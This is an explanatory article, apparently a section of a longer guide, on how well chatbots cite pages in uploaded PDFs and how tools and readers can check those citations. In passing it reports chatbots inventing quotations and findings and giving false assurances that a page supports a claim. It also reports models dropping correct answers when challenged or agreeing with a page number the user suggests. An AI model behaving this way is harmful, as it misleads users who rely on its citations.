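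The order of the documents also matters. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models tended to cite the first documents they received and consistently left out some of the relevant ones. They cited least often when the question called for a yes or no. The chatbot may be less likely to give a source if the student asks "Did attendance rise?" than if the student asks how much it rose.

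### Does it help to add citations in a second step?

Some software has the model write an answer without citations, then searches for sources to attach. These citations can't show where the answer came from, but they may still be correct, and the separate search lets the software look for support for each claim.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared adding citations after the answer is written with citing while writing it. They used Llama-3.1-8B for almost all the methods and measured citations to documents or sentences, not pages. Two people rated samples of the replies. The cited sources supported every claim in 78 percent of replies with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those with citations written during the answer. Invented or otherwise invalid citations appeared in 37 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second.

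Those ratings average several methods on each side, and the methods differed in more than their timing. The closest comparison is between the two versions that used ordinary retrieval. The table gives their scores for citation correctness, which combines precision and recall:

| Test | Cited during the answer | Cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 |
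| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 |

Citing during the answer scored higher than adding citations afterwards on three of the four tests, including the one with long documents. Saxena and colleagues still recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes work, partly because that method covered more of the expected sources in all four comparisons. But their coverage scores are hard to interpret, because they often differ widely from the recall scores for the same method even though the two measures are defined almost identically.

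Retrieval usually made a bigger difference than when the citations were written. On FEVER, it raised the correctness score from 27.2 to 76.9 for citations written during the answer and from 21.2 to 67.1 for those added afterwards. The results don't establish that either timing is better for page citations.

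## Can software detect and correct wrong page citations?

Software can detect most wrong page citations in short scanned documents, but it is much less reliable at finding the right page. The best evidence comes from AtomCite, a tool Qian and colleagues built to check citations in finished chatbot answers. It needs only the answer and the document, so it works with any chatbot.

### How AtomCite works

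Suppose the chatbot tells the student "Attendance rose by 3 percentage points (page 11)", but the finding is on the ninth page of the file. AtomCite would correct the citation in five steps:

1. It uses fixed rules to split the answer into claims and pairs each claim with each page it cites. Here there is one pair, the attendance claim and page 11.
2. It collects the text and image of page 11 and of the two pages on either side.
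3. It asks a language model to compare the claim with the text of page 11 and, separately, with the image. Neither check finds the 3-point rise, so it looks at pages 9, 10, 12 and 13, and finds the rise on page 9.
4. It combines the results and concludes that the claim is right but the page is wrong.
5. It changes the citation to page 9.

AtomCite would have kept the citation if page 11 had supported the claim, and removed the claim if none of the five pages had supported it. When the text confirms a claim but the image contradicts it, or the reverse, AtomCite keeps the claim and flags it for a person to check.

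AtomCite can remove true claims because it searches only two pages on either side of the cited page. If the chatbot had cited page 16, AtomCite would have searched pages 14 to 18, missed page 9 and deleted the claim.

A wider search doesn't solve this. In one version of the software, Qian and colleagues widened the range from one page on each side to five. The share of citations that were correct after repair fell from 91.8 to 86.9 percent, because the wider range included more pages that looked right but weren't.

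### The test on constructed errors

To test AtomCite, Qian and colleagues made 928 citations to English business and legal documents. They left 318 correct, gave 362 true claims the wrong page, and made 113 claims that the document only partly supported. The other 135 contained invented claims or altered details.

The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the cited page supported the claim. Every method except text-only checking used the page image.

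| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, with standard OCR | 84.5% | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| One direct question to the model | 87.9% | 81.8% | 88.4% |
| One question with a checklist | 88.1% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| AtomCite's steps in one long conversation | 87.5% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| AtomCite | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

Most of the citations were wrong, so software that rejected every one would have been right 65.7 percent of the time. When asked directly, Claude accepted 22.8 percent of the wrong citations and GPT accepted 14.9 percent, compared with 5 to 6 percent for AtomCite.

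Splitting each claim into smaller facts made AtomCite less accurate, because a single misread fact was enough to reject the whole claim. With splitting, AtomCite wrongly rejected about 10 percent of correct claims that contained one fact, 31 percent of those with two, and 79 percent of those with three or more.

AtomCite's corrections raised citation precision from 34.3 percent to 89.9 percent with Gemini, 87.7 percent with Claude and 87.0 percent with GPT. Qian and colleagues set the starting figure by building the test with 318 correct citations out of 928, so it doesn't show how often chatbots cite the wrong page.

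AtomCite kept about 92 percent of the correct claims. That figure must cover only claims that had the right page from the start. Another 111 claims were true, but their evidence was more than two pages from the cited page, so AtomCite could not repair them.

AtomCite could have corrected the other 251 wrong-page citations, and it moved 68 to 73 percent of them to the exact page in the answer key. Counting the 111 it could not have corrected, it repaired about half of all wrong-page citations. Much of the gain in precision therefore came from deleting claims.

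The test may also make repair look easier than it is in practice. In 237 of the 362 wrong-page cases, the right page was next to the cited one. A chatbot that confuses two similar tables could easily be 20 pages off.

### Why text alone fails on scans

With only the text from standard OCR, the software rejected 37 to 42 percent of the correct citations, compared with 9 to 10 percent for AtomCite. A better OCR program, MinerU 2.5, lowered the text-only rate to between 26 and 30 percent.

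OCR can miss stamps and handwriting and lose the layout of a table. One claim gave safflower's polyunsaturated fat content, which was in a nutrition table on the cited page. The extracted text had lost the table's columns, so nothing linked the number to its heading. The text-only check rejected the claim, but AtomCite confirmed it from the page image.

When only one of AtomCite's two checks confirmed a claim, the image check was right in 77 to 87 percent of cases. AtomCite therefore uses the image check's result unless the two checks directly contradict each other. When Qian and colleagues made it reject a claim if either check failed, its accuracy with Gemini fell from 93.7 to 86.3 percent.

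Images may matter less when the text is clean. In a separate test, AtomCite judged 92.3 to 92.7 percent of 2,687 legal citations correctly using only text. Results might be similar for journal articles with a good text layer, but the test used short legal passages rather than PDFs.

### Errors that chatbots made themselves

Qian and colleagues also ran AtomCite on the citations that chatbots had written for scanned business papers, using the 1,909 errors and 450 good citations from their audit.

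| Result | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite: errors detected | 97.7% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| AtomCite: good citations rejected | 5.5% | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Text only: errors detected | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Text only: good citations rejected | 43.8% | 48.2% | 49.3% |

Text-only checking detected slightly more errors, but only because it rejected so many citations, including nearly half of the correct ones.

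AtomCite's detection rates are less impressive than they look, because for 1,554 of the 1,909 errors, all the checkers in the study, including AtomCite, had agreed that the citation was wrong. AtomCite missed roughly 7 to 15 percent of the other 355, depending on the model. In every case it missed, the cited page supported part of the claim.

Finding a better page was much harder. Only 50.8 percent of the citations that AtomCite moved landed on a listed evidence page with Gemini, compared with 58.7 percent with Claude and 51.6 percent with GPT.

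Qian and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because their list of evidence pages is incomplete, so a citation moved to an unlisted page may still be correct. But the list also includes some pages that don't fully support the answer, which could make the figures too high. The figures are probably still underestimates, but nobody has checked the newly cited pages by hand.

A correction can also make a false claim more convincing. Suppose the chatbot writes that attendance rose by 3 points, mainly among the youngest pupils, and cites the tenth page. The student would find nothing about attendance there and become suspicious. If AtomCite failed to detect that the part about age was unsupported and moved the citation to the ninth page, the student would see the 3 points and might trust the rest of the claim.

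Qian and colleagues warn that AtomCite can attach a fabricated claim to a plausible page, and they recommend that a person review removals in high-stakes work. Reviewing page changes would also be sensible.

### Software that changes only the citation or the claim

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes a simpler tool developed at Amazon. It compares each fact in an answer with the documents a search retrieved, then replaces the citation with the closest match. It cites whole documents, not pages.

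Their tests of four models show why this can work. Depending on the model, 67 to 91 percent of the facts that the cited source didn't support were in another document the model had received, so the model had usually cited the wrong source instead of inventing the fact.

Basic keyword matching raised one model's share of correctly cited facts by 12 percent and took about a hundredth of a second per fact. Asking a language model to choose the source raised the share by only 7 percent and took about 1.6 seconds. But a version that combined keywords with search rankings made another model's citations worse. The test had only 50 questions, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

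Qian and colleagues wrote their own version of CiteFix to compare with AtomCite. When the right page was among those it could choose from, CiteFix chose it 80.5 percent of the time, more often than AtomCite. But it raised overall precision only from 34.3 to 50.3 percent, because it can't remove anything. If the chatbot invents a finding, CiteFix still cites the most similar page for it.

RARR, an older system, corrects the claim instead of the citation. It turns an answer into questions, searches the web for evidence, and edits any statement that conflicts with what it finds (Gao, Dai and colleagues, *RARR*, 2022). In one test, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 35.4 to 43.4 percent.

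Such a system could correct "5 points, page 224" to "3 points", whereas the version of AtomCite in these tests would remove the claim. Editing can also introduce errors. RARR changed a television drama's original network from NBC to MeTV after finding a page about watching the show on MeTV, which aired the reruns. Gao and colleagues also found that RARR tended to keep claims it had no evidence for.

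RARR can't change a page number, so it improved page citations only slightly. Qian and colleagues adapted it to read the cited page instead of searching the web, and precision rose from 34.3 to 36.8 percent.

### Finding the page from a quotation

If the chatbot quotes the article, software can find the page by searching the PDF for the quotation instead of relying on the chatbot's page number. But an exact search often fails even when the quotation is genuine. *ResearchQA* (2026) lists some causes, including words hyphenated at the end of a line, stray spaces inside words, and different styles of quotation mark.

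Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs*, built software that ignores these differences. If it still can't find an exact match, it looks for a passage with mostly the same words in the same order. In a test on 18,580 quotations from 1,020 chemistry papers, it located about 92 percent of the quotations, compared with 43.6 percent for an ordinary text search. Reviewers found that nearly all the passages it highlighted were exactly right.

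This is better news for the student than the results on scanned business papers, because the software needs a text layer and scientific articles usually have one. But the test didn't include invented quotations, and the software could let a wrong figure through because it accepts a match when at least 80 percent of the words agree. Five of the six words in "Attendance rose by 5 percentage points" match the real sentence, so the software would find the right page despite the wrong number. It would leave the 5 unhighlighted, but a reader might not notice.

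Comparing meanings instead of words would be riskier. *ResearchQA* rejects that method because an invented quotation on the right subject could pass.

### Reading the model's internals

Another approach is to measure which parts of a document a model drew on. Components called attention heads control how much the model uses each part of its input, and some are especially active in finding relevant passages.

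In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these components to rank pages directly. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the top-ranked page contained the evidence for 64.7 percent of questions, compared with 57.0 percent for the best search program they tested. The method looked for pages relevant to a question and did not check finished claims.

*MultAttnAttrib* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to find the passages and images behind an answer. On questions about images, the method had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.62 when the same model wrote the citations itself. It also took about 2 seconds per answer instead of 16. The paper didn't score page numbers, but software that knows where a passage or image is could easily supply its page.

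Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations, so the companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could use them, but outside developers can't.

Researchers can also change how a model cites by adjusting its internal workings. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, strengthening the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible for citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations on simple questions. On harder questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right sources rose only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

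### Is it better to check the answer or improve the search?

Chong compared these options by testing four additions to a document search system in all 16 combinations. Three changed how the system searched. The fourth checked the finished answer for missing parts, searched again for them, and rewrote the answer.

An AI judge scored the answers out of 5. The basic system averaged 3.60. Adding all three search improvements raised the average to 4.11, while adding only the check raised it to 4.31. The check also increased the average response time from 78 to 169 seconds.

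These scores measure the quality of the answers, not their citations. The check looked for omissions and didn't test whether a cited page supported a claim. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra search. Chong's results support checking answers for completeness, but they don't show that checking citations works better than giving the model the right pages in the first place.

### Cost and limits

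AtomCite cost about 2.4 cents per citation with Gemini 3.1 Pro at list prices, so checking an answer with 20 citations would cost about 48 cents. Asking a direct question cost 1.8 cents per citation, and one of the text-only methods cost 0.9 cents.

AtomCite worked just as well with cheaper models. Its accuracy was between 93.0 and 93.5 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at roughly a third of the price of the larger models.

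AtomCite's accuracy depended more on the documents. The 928 constructed cases came from two collections, and accuracy was about 95 percent on one and 87 to 88 percent on the other, which had longer files and included some PDFs that had never been on paper. Qian and colleagues tested only English documents and make no claims about ordinary digital PDFs, such as the student's article.

AtomCite also counts pages by their position in the file, which is a serious problem for journal articles. Suppose the journal had printed the breakfast article on pages 5 to 30. The cover sheet is the first page of the file, so printed page 5 would be the second page, and printed page 12, which has the attendance figure, would be the ninth. If a chatbot correctly cited "page 12", AtomCite would search around the twelfth page of the file. The ninth is three pages away, just outside the search range, so AtomCite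 would delete a true claim with a correct citation. To prevent this, a developer would have to convert the printed page numbers to PDF positions before running the check.

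## How can a reader check a page reference?

The safest way to check a page reference is to use the chatbot's number only as a hint for finding the passage in the PDF, then read the text around it and copy the page number from the page itself.

1. Select a sentence in the PDF and paste it into a blank document. If it arrives intact, the file has a usable text layer and a search should work. If the cursor can't select any text, the file needs OCR first. Use a PDF viewer that doesn't run OCR itself.
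2. Ask the chatbot for a short word-for-word quotation, with the page index, the printed page number and the section heading. The quotation provides words to search for, and the other details help if the search fails.
3. Search the PDF for three to five distinctive words from the quotation. In the breakfast article, "attendance" is on nearly every page, but "3 percentage points" is on very few.
4. Read the whole paragraph and the sentences on either side of it. They may limit the finding to one group or period, or show that the claim is someone else's.
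5. Copy the printed number from the header or footer. If the page has none, work it out from the nearest numbered page.
6. Take the author, title, volume and page range from the article's first page or the publisher's record. A chatbot may fill in a missing volume number from its training.

### Asking for a quotation

A prompt for the second step could read:

> For each claim, copy the sentence that supports it, word for word. Give the page's position in the PDF (counting the first page as 1), the number printed on the page, and the section heading. If one sentence doesn't support the whole claim, add another. Tell me if the author is describing or disputing someone else's work. If you can't see something I asked for, write "not visible".

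A quotation is easier to check than a page number because the student can search for it. MuPDF's *Build AI Citation in WebViewer*, a guide for developers, describes a function that automates the search and highlights the match.

Most recent models can supply quotations when asked. In Zhang and colleagues' test on clinical guidelines, 11 of the 14 models gave at least one genuine quotation for more than 90 percent of their claims. Many of those quotations supported only part of the claim, so the prompt asks for another sentence if one isn't enough.

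The reader should also ask the chatbot to quote the document exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on ten interview transcripts. The researchers told the models to draw concerns from the parent's own words but didn't require exact quotations. Only 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript, or 59.4 percent ignoring punctuation. The test was small, and it doesn't show how much a stricter instruction would have helped.

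Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, recommends a similar prompt that also asks whether the chatbot has described a correlation as a cause. In April 2026, Claude summarised a paper that Illingworth co-wrote and said it proved that poetry improves memory by 27 percent. The paper was about poetry workshops on environmental change and didn't study memory. Illingworth warns that a chatbot can invent the quotation too, so the reader still has to open the source.

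Asking a chatbot for a quotation makes a wrong page number easier to catch. No published study seems to have tested whether it also makes the page number more accurate.

Some software makes the passage easier to find. According to Adobe, AI citations in Acrobat's PDF Spaces include the document title, section and page number, and selecting one opens the original file. The student would still need to read the passage and check which number is on the page.

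### From "p. 9" to page 224

Suppose the chatbot tells the student that free breakfasts raised attendance by 3 percentage points, and cites "p. 9". The student can select text in the PDF, so they send the prompt above. The chatbot quotes "Attendance rose by 3 percentage points" and gives its location as PDF page 9, printed page 224, under "Results".

The student searches the file for "3 percentage points" and finds two matches. One is on the ninth page of the file, which has the page number 224 printed at the foot. The other is on the 26th, where the conclusion repeats the figure. The student chooses the first because it reports the result in full.

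The chatbot had left out the next sentence, "The increase was confined to the first term", so the student changes the claim to "attendance rose by 3 percentage points in the first term".

The article's first page gives the author's surname, Okafor, and the page range, 217–242. In MLA style, the in-text citation is (Okafor 224), and the works-cited entry gives the full range. Neither includes the 9, though the student may want to keep it in their notes to find the page again.

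### A genuine quotation from someone else

The student then asks whether any evidence points the other way. The chatbot answers that the article also reports no effect in some schools, and quotes "Free breakfasts had no effect on attendance" from PDF page 7, printed page 222. The search finds those exact words on the seventh page, which has 222 printed at the foot.

But in the sentence before the quotation, Okafor introduces a 2011 government report. In the sentence after it, Okafor points out that the report counted every pupil who had signed up for breakfast, including those who never came. Okafor is quoting the report to criticise it. If the student had stopped at the search, they would have credited Okafor with a finding that Okafor rejects.

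The student can cite page 222 for Okafor's criticism. To cite the report's finding, they should find the report through the article's reference list and check the quotation against the report itself. If they can't get the report, MLA style allows "qtd. in Okafor 222", which shows readers where the student found the words.

Quotation marks, indented text, a name with a year, or a phrase such as "according to" can show that a claim comes from another work. If the passage is at the top of a page, the name of the other work or its author may be at the bottom of the previous page.

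Chatbots can miss incorrect citations when asked to check them. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) ran a small test with about 35 legal citations, replacing each correct case with a case criticised in the correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about a third of the replacements. GPT-4o flagged nearly all of them, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the valid citations in a comparison set.

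### When a search misses a genuine quotation

A failed search doesn't prove that the chatbot invented a quotation. These are some common causes of failure, with ways around them:

| Cause | What the PDF's text may contain | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A word split between two lines | "percent-age points" | A phrase without the split word |
| A ligature, two letters stored as one character | "benefit" with "fi" as a single character | A nearby word without "fi", "fl" or "ff" |
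| Two columns | Lines from both columns mixed together | Three or four words from a single line |
| An OCR error | "Attendance r0se" | A different part of the sentence |

The chatbot may also have changed the quotation's punctuation or formatting. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, only 44.8 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source character for character, and another 23.9 percent differed only in details such as capital letters or symbols. The newer and larger Claude Opus 5 produced exact matches 99.5 percent of the time.

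If searches for two or three phrases fail, the student should read the page the chatbot cited, then the pages on either side and the section whose heading it gave. If the sentence isn't there either, the student shouldn't use the quotation.

### Why "are you sure?" is weak evidence

Asking "are you sure?" gives the chatbot no new information about the article. It may keep a wrong page number, or change a correct one because the question suggests a mistake.

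Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested this with 200 maths and reasoning questions. After each answer, they challenged the model with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run, "You are wrong!" These are the numbers of correct answers for three of the four models:

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
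| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 replaced 72 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 6 mistakes. The three models together corrected 23 of their 167 wrong answers. A chatbot with an uploaded file might do better because it could reread the page, but nobody seems to have tested "Are you sure?" on page citations.

Suggesting an answer is riskier still. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of small open models, found that asking the same question again almost never fixed a wrong answer. Telling the models the correct answer fixed many errors, but telling them a plausible wrong answer also made them abandon many correct ones for wrong ones. If the student asks "Isn't it on page 231?", the chatbot may agree just because the student supplied the number.

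A reader can get more useful results by giving a model the text of the cited page and asking whether that text supports the claim, but this isn't reliable either. In a larger test, Verma changed only the page number in real legal citations, then gave 14 model configurations the text of the new page. The configurations caught 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in citations from court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in those from legal briefs. The true rates may be slightly higher, because a few of the altered citations may still have been valid.

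GPT-5 often cited invented text to support the wrong page. In one case, it accepted a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos as the source of a rule about reading statements in context, and quoted a sentence that wasn't there. For roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed, it gave a similar assurance that the page contained the support.

Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words were on the page. This made them more likely to reject citations, including valid ones. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, the share of wrong pages caught in the court opinions rose from 59.8 to 73.2 percent, and the share of valid citations rejected rose from 13.1 to 19.5 percent.

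### What can spot checks prove?

A student with a long list of citations may want to check only a few. If 10 percent of the citations are wrong, each random check has a 90 percent chance of landing on a good one. The chance that ten checks all land on good citations is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. It takes 29 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of citations that are wrong | Chance that 10 checks find no error | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
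|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 6 |

Ten correct citations in a row are fairly weak evidence that the rest are correct. Even if a quarter of the citations were wrong, a reader who checked ten would find no error about 6 percent of the time.

These figures assume a very long list. With a list of 40 citations that contains 4 errors, a student who checked ten would miss every error 30 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the student would need to check 21 citations, which is more than half the list.

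The student also has to choose the citations at random, because the first ten may come from one article while the errors are in another. The arithmetic assumes that the student recognises every error they check. If 10 percent of a very long list is wrong and they overlook one error in five, they need 36 checks instead of 29.

Spot checks work best for mistakes that affect a whole file. If the chatbot has used PDF positions throughout the breakfast article, the first check will reveal it, and the student can correct every page number by the same offset. But finding one misattributed quotation doesn't correct any others, so a student who finds one should check the rest of the list.

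### When every citation needs checking

Spot checks may be enough for private notes or for deciding which articles to read. The student should check every citation in work they submit or publish, and so should anyone using the answer for a medical, legal or financial decision. Every direct quotation needs checking too, because even one invented quotation misrepresents its supposed author.

Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it takes perhaps ten. At those rates, 40 citations would take between 80 minutes and nearly seven hours. Checking several citations to the same PDF should be quicker, since the file is already open.

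Several courts have made checking compulsory:

- In New South Wales, Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions to verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. They must also verify references to evidence, and can't use generative AI for the check. The Supreme Court of NSW (2025) added the word "solely" to the ban in its own version, which suggests that AI can assist with a check but can't replace a person.
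- Ireland's Court of Appeal and High Court issued rules that took effect on September 1, 2026, according to Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI*. The Journal reported that people responsible for court documents must independently verify AI-generated material, and that checking it with another AI tool isn't sufficient.
- Northern Ireland will apply a similar rule to civil cases from January 6, 2027. A court may reject documents or order the offender to pay costs, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*.
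- In India, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh told judicial officers to verify all AI-generated citations before using them in orders, according to LiveLaw's *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* (2026).

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, holds people responsible for the content of their court documents whether or not they used AI.

RPI Library's *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, updated in November 2025, still recommends library search, Google Scholar or a subject database for academic work, even though chatbots can now search the web. These are also good places to find the publisher's record of an uploaded article.

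### Do people open the citations?

Most people seem to open very few references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of their answers. Even so, the students rarely looked at the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and students hovered over about 22 percent of them and clicked about 12 percent. Students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

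A much larger study found even fewer clicks in web search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary of search results. The researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, so they may have missed some clicks.

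Neither study involved uploaded PDFs. A lawyer checking a contract probably opens more citations than someone looking up a fact on Google, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

The design of the software also affects how much people look at sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants wrote essays with an AI assistant. Those who saw sources in a sidebar hovered over them 33 times on average, compared with 26 times for those who saw them below the answer. Both groups looked at sources significantly more often than participants whose sources appeared only when they hovered over a citation or expanded a list. But all the groups put about the same number of citations in their essays.
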